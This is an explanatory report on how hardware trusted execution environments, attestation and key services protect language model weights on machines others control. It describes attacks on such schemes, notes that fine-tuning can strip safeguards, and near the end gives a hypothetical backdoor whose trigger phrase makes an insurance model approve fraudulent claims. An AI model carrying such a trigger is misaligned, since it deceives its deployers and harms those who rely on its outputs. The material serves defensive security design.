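# What hardware trusted execution environments guarantee for deployed model weights

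## What is a trusted execution environment, and who takes part when a model is deployed?

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that neither the operating system nor the computer's administrators can read or alter what runs inside. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who want to process medical records or payment data on rented servers. AI companies want to protect the numbers that make up their models when those models run on machines that other people control or that intruders might break into.

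The general practice is called confidential computing. The usual definition, from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), is the protection of data "in use" by means of computation "in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The consortium is an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Data in use is data in a computer's memory while a processor works on it, as opposed to data on a disk or crossing a network. Ordinary encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but not data in use.

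### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A language model has an architecture, which fixes the order of the calculations, and weights, which are numbers used in those calculations. During training, a computer adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model predicts its training data well. Engineers also call the weights parameters, and they state a model's size as its number of parameters.

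A laboratory might train a model with 70 billion parameters and ship it to a company that will run it in its own data centre. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes (GB). If they were stored on the company's disks as an ordinary file, an administrator could copy them over a ten-gigabit network connection in about two minutes.

A stolen copy of a model's weights would be worth nearly as much as the original. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to recreate such a model needs that computing power, plus the training data and the algorithmic know-how. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. Many more employees know the architecture, and the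 thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). These prices are two years old, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running it is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter. Nobody can recall weights after their release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the same is true of leaked weights.

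Someone with a copy of the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, which alters its weights. Most uses are ordinary. For example, an insurer might fine-tune a model on its own claims letters. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), writing about models whose weights anyone can download, warn that users can also fine-tune a model to get around its built-in safeguards.

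The laboratory can encrypt the weights file in transit and on disk, but it cannot easily keep the weights encrypted while the model runs. To produce each token, the processor multiplies incoming numbers by the weights, layer after layer, and ordinary multiplication of encrypted numbers does not give usable results. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint design study by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, therefore treats full decryption as a requirement of inference (running a trained model).

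Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, would remove the requirement, but it is still far too slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), to process a 128-token prompt with a model of only 8 billion parameters. Current systems also tend to protect the user's data rather than the model owner's weights. For example, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, encrypted the user's prompt but left the weights unencrypted on the server.

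### What the hardware seals off

An enclave allows decryption but restricts where it happens. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that an enclave has isolated memory, cannot be debugged from outside, and supports attestation.

The operating system on a server can usually read the memory of every program, and so can the hypervisor, the software layer that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The processor blocks both from reading an enclave's isolated memory, and it encrypts the data stored there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works when the enclave is a whole virtual machine. An encryption engine on the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, using a temporary key unique to that virtual machine. Someone who reads the memory chips directly gets only encrypted data.

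The hardware disables debugging tools for the enclave because an administrator could use them to read the weights while the model runs. Programmers routinely use these tools to pause a running program at a breakpoint, inspect its values and trace its steps.

Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which software the enclave runs. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE by three properties: data confidentiality (outsiders cannot view the data), data integrity (they cannot add, remove or alter data) and code integrity (they cannot add, remove or alter code). It lists attestation as a common but optional feature of a TEE, though the 2022 revision added the word "attested" to the definition of confidential computing. Requiring attestation makes sense for a model owner, because without it the enclave might hold any program, including one that the company wrote to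 save the decrypted weights to a disk.

All this has to happen in hardware because the administrator controls the software. If a module in the operating system's kernel enforced the isolation, the administrator could load another module that switched it off. The Confidential Computing Consortium's list of possible outsiders includes the operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators, service providers, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the machine. The stated aim, which is more modest than some vendors' marketing, is that an attack by the machine's owner should not be "economically or logically viable", though states and some academic institutions may judge this differently. Researchers have found flaws in the enclave products of both Intel and AMD.

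### Measurement, attestation and the root of trust

To know from a distance what runs in the company's data centre, the laboratory relies on a hash, a short value that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it. With the widely used hash function SHA-256, "hello" produces a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces an entirely different one that begins 185f8db3. The software in an enclave is much longer, but if someone at the company adds even one line that writes the weights to a disk, the new hash will look nothing like the old one.

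A measurement is a hash of the software that goes into the enclave. It has to include the software that starts before the final program, because a modified operating system could tamper with that program. In the design that Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches for the company's own servers, a security chip therefore measures each boot stage, and one hash represents the final result.

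Because the company could look up the correct hash and send it, the hardware signs the measurement with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The secret originates in the root of trust. NVIDIA burns a unique key into the fuses of each GPU during manufacture, as Gu and colleagues explain. Only a dedicated security processor on the GPU can read it. The GPU derives another key from secrets in the silicon and uses it to sign its attestation reports. A chain of certificates links that signing key to NVIDIA's own root certificate.

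The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example of the whole exchange, which in the case of the laboratory and the company would run as follows:

1. The laboratory's server opens a secure connection to the enclave and sends it a challenge, such as a random number that it has never used before.
2. The enclave passes the challenge to the trusted hardware and requests evidence of the software and data now in place.
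3. The hardware gathers the measurements, signs them together with the challenge, and the enclave returns the result.
4. The server checks the signature, compares the measurements with values that it already holds for approved software, and confirms that its own challenge is in the reply.

The challenge stops the company from recording a valid answer and replaying it after changing the software. The laboratory can compute the approved hash for its own program, but it relies on reference files that NVIDIA publishes for the GPU firmware's approved values. If all the reported values match the approved ones, the laboratory can release the key that decrypts the weights.

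A matching hash shows that the enclave holds the program the laboratory approved, but not that the program is free of flaws. If the laboratory's engineers missed a bug that can leak the weights, attestation will still succeed. The scheme also depends on the chip maker, which is not a party to the contract between the two organisations. Both organisations have to trust that the chip maker's secret keys have not leaked and that its hardware measures what the chip maker says it measures.

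### From a single process to the GPU

Early enclaves, such as those created with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), isolate a single process, or running program. Later products isolate an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. These confidential virtual machines, which Intel sells as Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD as SEV-SNP, are easier to use because existing software can run in them with little or no change. The disadvantage, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe, is that the operating system and its services are also inside the protected boundary, and each gives an attacker another possible target.

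Neither was enough for a large model, because the heavy arithmetic takes place on GPUs, which have their own memory and connect to the main processor over a link that the host can tap. Encryption can protect code and data on that link, but they must be in plain form in the GPU's memory before the GPU can use them. Academic proposals for a GPU enclave go back at least to Graviton in 2018, but Gu and colleagues note that its designers could test it only in emulation, because NVIDIA's hardware was closed to them. NVIDIA later shipped the first commercial version with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100.

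GPU confidential computing works only as an extension of a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, so the laboratory has to trust two pieces of hardware, usually from two manufacturers, and the encrypted link between them. It also has to trust much of the design without seeing the details, because NVIDIA has published only high-level descriptions. Gu and colleagues had to work out the internals from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. Their H100s had 80 GB of memory each, so the laboratory's 140 GB of weights would need at least two, not counting the memory needed for prompts.

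### Four roles in three arrangements

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference computation: the model owner, the user who supplies the data, and a service provider, which may be a cloud or a computing service on a customer's own premises. For questions about control, it helps to split the service provider into a deployer and a host operator, because the organisation that owns the computers often doesn't decide what they are used for. The model owner holds the rights to the weights and wants them kept secret. The deployer puts the model to use and decides what it is asked to do. The host operator runs the physical machines. End users type the prompts and read the answers.

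One organisation can fill several roles, and which ones it combines determines whom the enclave has to keep out.

| Arrangement | Model owner | Deployer | Host operator | End users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own service | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory, or a cloud it rents from | The laboratory's customers |
| A third-party cloud | Laboratory | A company that builds on the model | Cloud provider | The company's staff or customers |
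| The deployer's own premises | Laboratory | Company | The same company | The company's staff or customers |

When a laboratory runs its own service, the owner and deployer are the same, and the enclave mainly protects the weights from hackers who have got into the network or from a dishonest employee. Anthropic's plan for this case uses a small trusted program, the loader, which decrypts the weights and never releases them. Most of the inference software stays outside the enclave, where engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. When Anthropic published the plan in June 2025, methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, so for the time being it would rely on its computing providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. Anthropic described the work as early research.

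In a third-party cloud, the host operator is a separate business with thousands of other customers. The laboratory wants to use its data centres without showing it the model, and the cloud provider wants to be able to tell customers truthfully that it cannot see what they run. It is therefore important that the root of trust comes from the chip maker. Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* describes Azure's root of trust as outside the cloud provider's control. The deployer in this arrangement, such as a software firm that builds a legal assistant on the model, never touches the hardware.

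The 70-billion-parameter model goes to the company's own premises. The company may choose this arrangement so that its documents never leave the building, or because a nearby machine answers faster. The laboratory may agree to it to win a customer that would never send its data to a cloud. The company is then both the deployer and the host operator. It owns the servers, employs the administrators, controls access to the room and can open the cases, so the enclave has to hide the weights from the company itself. The company also chooses the prompts, and if it insists on privacy, the laboratory will never see them.

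## How do the weights reach the processor and run there without the host reading them?

The laboratory encrypts the weights before they leave its building and releases the key only to an enclave that passes attestation. The company's administrators can store, move and copy the file freely because they only ever hold encrypted data.

### From the laboratory's disk to the enclave's memory

The laboratory first generates a random key, the data encryption key, and encrypts the 140 GB file with it. It then encrypts, or wraps, that key with a second one, the key encryption key, which stays inside a key management service (key service for short). The key service uses its keys on request, for example to unwrap another key, but doesn't give them out. Engineers call this two-layer scheme envelope encryption. The key service only has to process the data encryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long,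 instead of the 140 GB file.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that in this scheme, access to the weights depends on having permission under the key service's policy rather than on knowing a key. The company can therefore keep the encrypted file and the wrapped key on its ordinary disks. An administrator can still copy the file in two minutes, but can't decrypt the copy without that permission.

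The company's staff launch the enclave on the company's machine. The program inside it, called the loader, decrypts the weights and runs the model. Anyone at the company can inspect and disassemble the loader before launch, so the laboratory can't hide a key in it. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the loader therefore contains no secrets and no details of any particular model, and the same loader can serve many models. It has no network connection of its own, only a fixed channel to the host, which relays its messages.

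The hardware measures the loader at launch, and the key then travels as follows:

1. The loader generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves the enclave.
2. The loader asks the hardware for an attestation document that contains both the measurement and the temporary public key, under a single signature.
3. Through the host, the loader opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the attestation document and the wrapped data key.
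4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its policy. If both pass, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The loader recovers the data key with its private key, copies in the weights file and decrypts it in the enclave's memory.

The enclave uses temporary keys because the host carries every message. Without them, an administrator could let a genuine enclave produce a valid attestation document, pass it to the key service and have the data key sent back in a form that the administrator can read. The hardware's signature covers the enclave's public key, so replacing that key would invalidate the document. Recording the reply doesn't help the administrator either, because the only key that can decrypt it disappears when the enclave stops.

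NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key service split among several programs. An agent inside the confidential virtual machine collects evidence from the main processor and the GPU and sends it to a key broker outside. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with known good measurements and can delegate part of the check to online services run by NVIDIA or Intel. If everything matches, the agent receives a token and exchanges it for the key, so the laboratory releases nothing until both pieces of hardware have been checked. Attestation can't rule out bugs in the software, so NVIDIA overstates the guarantee when it writes that the hardware "mathematically proves" that the enclave is secure.

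### Where the key service runs

Anyone who controls the key service can decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud that hosts the enclave, in an account that belongs to the laboratory. Some cloud key services have a built-in way to release a key only to an approved enclave, but an administrator can edit the policy that sets this restriction. For example, an intruder who takes over the laboratory's administrator account at Amazon Web Services can find the encrypted weights in storage, look up which key protects them, grant themselves permission to decrypt, and download the result. A compromised cloud provider is a danger for the same reason.

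The laboratory could instead run its own key service on its own machine. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this eliminates the risk that an attacker edits the policy. That seems slightly overstated, since an intruder on the laboratory's machine could presumably change the rules there too, but an attacker could no longer change them through the cloud account. The laboratory would also have to secure a connection over the internet, build a service that protects its keys, and write code that validates attestation documents correctly. Each is a serious engineering job, and a mistake in the validation code could release the key to the wrong program.

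The third place to keep the key is inside the enclave, which generates the key and never releases it. This removes the outside connection but not the engineering work. Some enclaves would also lose the key after a restart, because they have neither permanent storage nor a way to reproduce the same secret random numbers. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the enclave running all the time and holding the key in its encrypted memory, but this adds further complications.

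The top two of RAND's five security levels for model weights are for models with dangerous capabilities and cover attackers up to the most capable states. Both require an enclave that generates and stores the key itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think this effectively rules out the other two places for the key. A commercial model on the company's premises may not need that much protection. A key service on the laboratory's own machine is probably the natural choice there, because the company's machines are already separate from the laboratory's cloud account.

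Wherever the service runs, the laboratory should log every use of the key. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when an enclave has to decrypt the weights. None of this protects the weights if an unencrypted copy remains on the training servers. The laboratory can destroy that copy once it has encrypted the weights, or it can do the last stages of training inside an enclave.

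### Why other people need to check the loader

The loader can read the decrypted weights, and it has a channel to the host. The hardware isolation keeps outsiders from reading the loader's memory, but it would not stop the loader from sending the weights over that channel, so somebody has to read the loader's code to check that it doesn't.

The laboratory wants to be sure that the loader doesn't leak weights, and the company wants the same assurance for documents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that all parties must be able to audit the source code. The model owner and the service provider can own the code jointly or publish it, which would also let end users check it.

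Reading the source code is not enough, however, because the enclave runs a compiled program and the measurement is a hash of that program. An intruder on the server that compiles the loader could add instructions that appear in no source file. That server is an attractive target because the added instructions would run in the one place where the weights are readable. Even without an intruder, if the laboratory compiles the loader, the company can't tell whether the laboratory added a function that copies the company's documents, and if the company compiles it, the laboratory has the same worry about its weights.

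A reproducible build solves this by turning the same source code into a bit-for-bit identical program every time. The laboratory compiles the loader and publishes the result, the company compiles the same source code on its own computers, and the two compare hashes. Ordinary build tools often produce different output each time for trivial reasons, such as writing the current time into the file. The build typically has three stages (compiling the program, packing it into a container with the libraries it needs, and turning the container into an enclave image), and all three have to be reproducible.

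Where that isn't feasible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source code, or using a loader that a third party has built and checked. Both are weaker, because analysis can miss things and a third party is one more organisation to trust.

The loader also brings in third-party code, such as a language interpreter and libraries, and a flaw in any of it could expose the weights. It is safer to start from an empty image and add only what the loader needs. The tools that build the enclave can also be compromised. A speaker at the 2016 Black Hat security conference showed that build utilities for Intel's SGX were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with malware.

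NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict and doesn't require the parties to have unrestricted review of each other's source code. Instead, they agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules and a policy for releasing the key. Only high-assurance deployments may need source review or reproducible builds. A laboratory that wrote and compiled the loader itself can accept this for its weights, provided nobody has tampered with its build server. The company bears most of the remaining risk because it has to take the laboratory's word for what happens to the company's documents.

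Current practice is closer to NVIDIA's position. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system for running models confidentially, surveyed six earlier designs and found none whose complete serving system an outsider could rebuild from source and check bit for bit. Apple publishes the software images of its Private Cloud Compute, but only part of the source code and build process. Google and Anthropic have published neither code nor binaries for their designs.

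### Across the link to the GPU

The main processor's enclave can now read the weights, but they still have to reach the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. The host can tap this connection.

There are several ways to extend the protection to an accelerator (a GPU or other AI chip). Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one in which the accelerator obtains the decryption key directly, so the main processor only passes along data it can't read and needs no enclave. They also describe one for accelerators with no confidential mode, in which the hardware reserves the accelerator for the enclave but transfers stay unencrypted. They call this approach "not airtight". NVIDIA's GPUs use a third method, in which the processor's enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them across.

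The two sides need shared keys for this. When the GPU starts up, the driver inside the confidential virtual machine and a controller on the GPU agree on a master secret using an industry protocol called SPDM. They then derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, which move bulk data and use different keys for each direction.

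A program in the confidential virtual machine also checks that the GPU is genuine. It fetches the GPU's certificates but replaces the root certificate with its own local copy, so that a tampered driver can't make a fake GPU appear genuine. It then checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked, and requests the attestation report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The program compares these hashes with NVIDIA's reference values, and if they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

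The weights then move to the GPU in small pieces. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so both sides use a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. Software in the virtual machine encrypts each piece and puts it in the buffer. The GPU's copy engine fetches it over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the GPU's protected memory. A counter goes up with every transfer, so if the host puts an old piece back into the buffer, the check fails.

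Gu and colleagues could not observe all of this directly, so they inferred part of it from the calls that NVIDIA's closed software makes to an encryption library. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide some independent support in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They monitored the same library on a B200, a GPU from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, while 8.25 gibibytes (GiB) moved from the GPU to the host. They counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, or about half a megabyte per call. This is good evidence that bulk data crosses the link encrypted, though weights travel in the opposite direction, from host to GPU. If loading uses pieces of the same size, the 140 GB would need about 270,000 of them.

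On the GPU, the weights go into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the memory. A firewall blocks the host from reading this region over PCIe. It also hides most of the control registers, small storage cells through which software configures the GPU. Gu and colleagues tried to read about four million register positions on an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned a value, and the researchers want NVIDIA to explain what they are for. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed the protected region, the hardware also stops it from using any other memory, so a program on the GPU can't simply copy the weights to memory the host can read.

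The model needs at least two H100s. NVIDIA's first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. Later releases support several, but they encrypt only the PCIe traffic. They leave traffic over NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs, unencrypted for speed. Each GPU receives its share of the weights over PCIe, so NVLink carries mostly intermediate results when the model answers a prompt. These still derive from the weights and the prompts, and a model owner might reasonably not want the company to collect them.

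*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) examines the alternative of joining several virtual machines that each have one GPU. All data must then pass through the main processors, which limits the speed to 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without confidential computing.

The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic, but for a model of this size it is simpler to use one GPU. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the whole model fits with about 43 GB to spare, and no weights or intermediate results need to cross NVLink.

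### Are the weights encrypted in the GPU's memory?

Main processors encrypt an enclave's memory. On whether GPUs do the same, the sources disagree.

The evidence suggests that data in the H100's memory is unencrypted. Gu and colleagues, who studied the hardware most closely, hold this view. Chrapek and colleagues also describe the memory as unencrypted and consider this a security disadvantage compared with main processors. *OpenPcc* calls the memory encrypted, but only in passing and without evidence.

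It is harder to tell whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, a sister model of the B200, introduces memory encryption, but they had no access to one in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also say that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the system encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, the command channel and NVLink. They tested the system's speed and assumed it was secure.

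Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) take the opposite view in *CloakLM*. They say that on both Hopper and Blackwell, the weights sit in GPU memory as plaintext, protected only by access controls, because encrypting every memory access would be too slow. Their product scrambles the layout of weights in GPU memory, so they have some stake in this claim.

The two NVIDIA documents that describe this architecture don't establish whether GPU memory is encrypted. One mentions "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on processor enclaves paired with Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, without specifying which memory. The other, *Trust & Threat Model*, says that the weights become readable only inside the measured workload and the protected GPU session, which would be true whether or not GPU memory is encrypted.

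Speed measurements offer only weak evidence about whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. When a model writes its answer token by token, the GPU spends much of its time reading weights from memory, so slow memory encryption should noticeably delay the output. Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown after removing other causes, so either Blackwell doesn't encrypt its memory or the encryption adds almost no delay.

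Until NVIDIA publishes a clear specification, a cautious model owner should assume that GPU memory holds the weights in plaintext on both generations. This makes little difference against an administrator who works only with software, because the firewall blocks access to the protected region. The risk is that someone at the company opens the machine and tries to read the memory directly. The memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip, and Gu and colleagues think that opening the package would be difficult and would probably destroy it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks.

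### What the protection costs

Loading the weights takes noticeably longer. Asad and Grunseid measured confidential transfers from the host to the GPU at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another. At those speeds, the 140 GB would take between 14 and 40 seconds to load, compared with about 3 seconds at the 51.6 GB per second they measured without protection. The delay occurs only when the model starts, because the weights then stay on the GPU. They did not measure how long attestation and virtual machine startup take.

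The cost of running the model varies much more:

| Study | Model | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One H100 | 4.4–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3, 8 billion, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, compressed, modified software | One B200 | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, modified software | Four B200s | 1.5% |
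| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, modified software | Eight B200s | About 3% |

Throughput, the number of tokens per second, falls mainly because of communication with the GPU. The arithmetic runs at nearly full speed.

In each step, the GPU produces one token for every request it is handling, and the host sends it a long series of small jobs to do this. Submitting each job to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the command has to go through the encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid give the added time per step as the number of submissions multiplied by about 12 microseconds.

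The formula closely matched measurements from a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The model's serving software, vLLM, sends about 185 submissions per step, so the formula predicts roughly 2.2 milliseconds of extra time per step. The measured time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28. Throughput fell by a third, although encryption itself used only 0.5% of the processor's time.

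Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the series of jobs once and submitting it as a single unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In an artificial test with about 181 submissions per step, this cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

The loss of 34–39% in the table has a related cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the host while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copy to a separate thread removes nearly all of the loss, but the major serving programs do not yet do this by default. A skilled team can achieve the low figures, but a company that installs ordinary software may well lose a third of its capacity. Asad and Grunseid also work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in reporting low losses.

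With several GPUs, NVLink encryption reduces bandwidth by 10–18%, a loss that software can't remove. GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so throughput drops most when the answer is short. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers.

A company could also run the model without GPUs. In a study partly supported by Intel, Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 entirely on Intel processors. On a single processor, throughput fell by 5–6% with SGX and 6–11% with TDX, mainly because the processor encrypts its memory. On two processors, the loss with TDX rose to 12–24% because the link between them also needs encryption and the TDX software did not follow instructions about where to place data. The 70-billion-parameter version, the same size as the laboratory's model, needed two processors and could no longer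 produce a token every 200 milliseconds, which the researchers take as roughly human reading speed. Processors can be cheaper for small models with few simultaneous requests, but they are a poor fit for the laboratory.

The result closest to the running example is for Qwen2.5 on a single B200. That model has 72 billion parameters, but its compressed weights take up far less than 140 GB. Neither study measured a model of this size split across two H100s.

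### Who protects weights this way?

The components are on the market. Microsoft and Google rent out H100s in confidential mode, and NVIDIA lists 14 partners for its architecture, including Red Hat, Intel, Dell and HPE. NVIDIA does not name any AI lab whose weights run on a customer's machines under this protection.

The best-known confidential system for AI is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. It protects users' data. Apple runs the service on its own hardware, so it has no outside host to hide the weights from. Google's Private AI Compute has a similar purpose, and Anthropic has described a design but not a finished deployment. Jain and colleagues estimate that most models in use today run without confidential computing, and they attribute this to the added delay, which they put at 10–20%.

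## What exactly is guaranteed about the weights?

The measured program P takes the weights w and a model input x. In the running example, P is the loader, w is the 140 GB of weights and x is a prompt. Confidentiality means that the host learns nothing about w beyond what P sends out and what timing and sizes reveal. Integrity means that the output is P(w, x), or the run fails visibly. Both guarantees hold for every x, so neither restricts which inputs the company can give the model.

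Cryptographers define "learns nothing" precisely with a thought experiment. Suppose an outsider knows the program, prompts, answers, timings and file sizes, but has never had access to the machine. The outsider writes a fake record of everything the host observed, such as encrypted files and traffic. If nobody can tell the fake record from the real one, the host learned nothing about w beyond what the outsider's information already reveals.

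Size is an exception because encryption hides the content of a file but not its length. An administrator who sees a 140 GB file and guesses two bytes per parameter can work out that the model has about 70 billion parameters. The laboratory could pad the file with meaningless data, but the time the model takes per token would still hint at its size. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing and similar traces, can sometimes reveal much more than size.

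Integrity means that P could have produced the answer from w and x, using random numbers drawn inside the enclave. The same prompt can still give different answers, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. An integrity failure is visible only to someone who checks. If an employee's software never requests attestation, an administrator could run a cheaper model outside the enclave and pass off its answers as the real model's.

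The guarantee ends at the enclave's boundary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deliver prompts. In the simpler one, the service provider decrypts each prompt and passes it to the enclave, and the answer returns the same way, so the provider can read and edit both. In the other, only the enclave can decrypt the prompt. Users can rely on the answer only in the second case. NVIDIA likewise excludes network connections from its guarantee and expects applications to set up their own secure channels.

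### What has to be true first

Both guarantees assume sound hardware, uncompromised vendor keys and a correct P.

A hardware flaw can expose the weights even when attestation succeeds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that someone could tamper with the hardware before it reaches the data centre. This risk is a particular concern when a laboratory's customer buys the servers, because the customer could modify them between delivery and installation.

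A thief who obtained the vendor's signing key could forge an attestation document that contains the right measurement for a program on an ordinary laptop. The laboratory's key service would accept the signature and send the data key to the laptop. A practical way to break the hash function or the cipher would be just as damaging. The company holds the encrypted file for years and could keep a copy until someone finds such a method, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". By then the model may have little commercial value, but any dangerous capabilities could still matter.

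A correct P uses the weights only for inference and has no bug that lets the host take it over. For example, a mistake in the code that reads prompts could let an attacker run instructions inside the enclave by sending a specially written prompt. If the laboratory fixes the bug in version 4 of the loader but forgets to remove version 3's measurement from the key service's policy, the company can still launch version 3, pass attestation and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The policy also has to reject enclaves in debug mode.

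### Which weights did the program load?

The hardware computes the launch measurement before any weights arrive. The loader is generic, so its measurement is the same whether it later loads the laboratory's newest model, last year's model or a file that an administrator made up. Once the weights are in the enclave, the hardware stops the host from altering them, but it doesn't establish that they were the right weights. P has to check that, which it can do in several ways.

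Authenticated encryption adds a short tag, computed from the file and the key, to the encrypted file. If anyone changes even one bit of the file, the tag no longer matches and P stops. AES-GCM, a common cipher of this kind, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one message, so the 140 GB must be split into at least three pieces, each with its own tag. The tags should cover the position of each piece and the version of the model. Otherwise, the host could swap two pieces, or mix pieces of two models that share a key, and every tag would still match.

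A valid tag shows only that the file came from someone with the data key. If an administrator could make the loader accept the company's own key, the loader would also accept the company's own weights. The key service must therefore wrap new data keys only for the laboratory, and the loader must verify that it is connected to the real key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe interception of this connection as "potentially devastating". An administrator with a fake key service could run different weights in an enclave that passes attestation, but couldn't decrypt the laboratory's weights this way.

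The laboratory can also sign the file with a private key and put the matching public key in the loader. The company can safely read the public key because it isn't secret, and the launch measurement covers it along with the rest of the loader. The architecture NVIDIA describes for customers' own data centres supports signed model files as well as encrypted ones.

A third option is for the loader to hash the decrypted weights and include the hash in a second attestation document. The first document, which is used to release the key, cannot include this hash because the loader does not have the weights yet. The second document lets the company check that it has the model it paid for, and lets an outside evaluator check that this is the model the evaluator tested.

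None of these checks can show that the weights behave as intended. Suppose the laboratory trains the model to assess insurance claims, and one of its engineers plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The altered weights, w′, recommend full payment of any claim letter that contains the words "grey heron", and otherwise behave like w. The engineer's colleagues don't notice the change, so they encrypt w′, sign it and publish its hash.

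At the company, every check gives the same result as it would for a sound model. The hardware measures the usual loader, and the key service releases the key. The tag matches and the signature is valid. The hash of the loaded file matches the published one because the laboratory published the hash of w′. When a letter with the trigger arrives, the enclave computes P(w′, x), as integrity requires, and the insurer pays a fraudulent claim.

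If an administrator at the company had swapped in w′ after the laboratory signed w, the signature check would have caught it. The checks cover the weights only from the moment of signing. To guard against a backdoor planted earlier, the laboratory has to test the model and control who can change it during training, and tests can easily miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

### Freshness and availability

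Freshness means that data read from memory is the latest version written. Encryption alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose the enclave stores 5 in encrypted memory and later overwrites it with 4. An attacker who copied the encrypted 5 can write it back to the same place, and the processor will decrypt it normally because it is genuine data. A tag doesn't prevent this if the attacker also restores the old tag.

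The processor needs a record that the attacker can't roll back to detect the old copy. It can keep a counter for each block of memory and combine the counters in a tree of hashes, with the top of the tree stored on the chip. Intel's first SGX processors did this for a small region of memory. TDX and SEV-SNP protect far more memory without such a tree. They rely on other checks to stop the host's software from restoring old data, and researchers have bypassed those checks by tampering with the memory hardware.

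Old copies of data in memory matter little for the weights because the weights don't change while the model runs. Old copies matter more for data that does change, such as a prompt count or the state of a conversation.

The weights file has its own freshness problem, because its tag and signature stay valid after a newer version is released. If the laboratory discovers that version 1 of its model has weak safeguards and ships version 2, the company can still give the loader the version 1 file. After a restart, a loader without permanent storage has no record of having run version 2. The laboratory can put a minimum version number in the loader, or have its key service stop releasing the key for version 1. Neither step affects an enclave that already has version 1 in memory, which can keep running until someone stops it.

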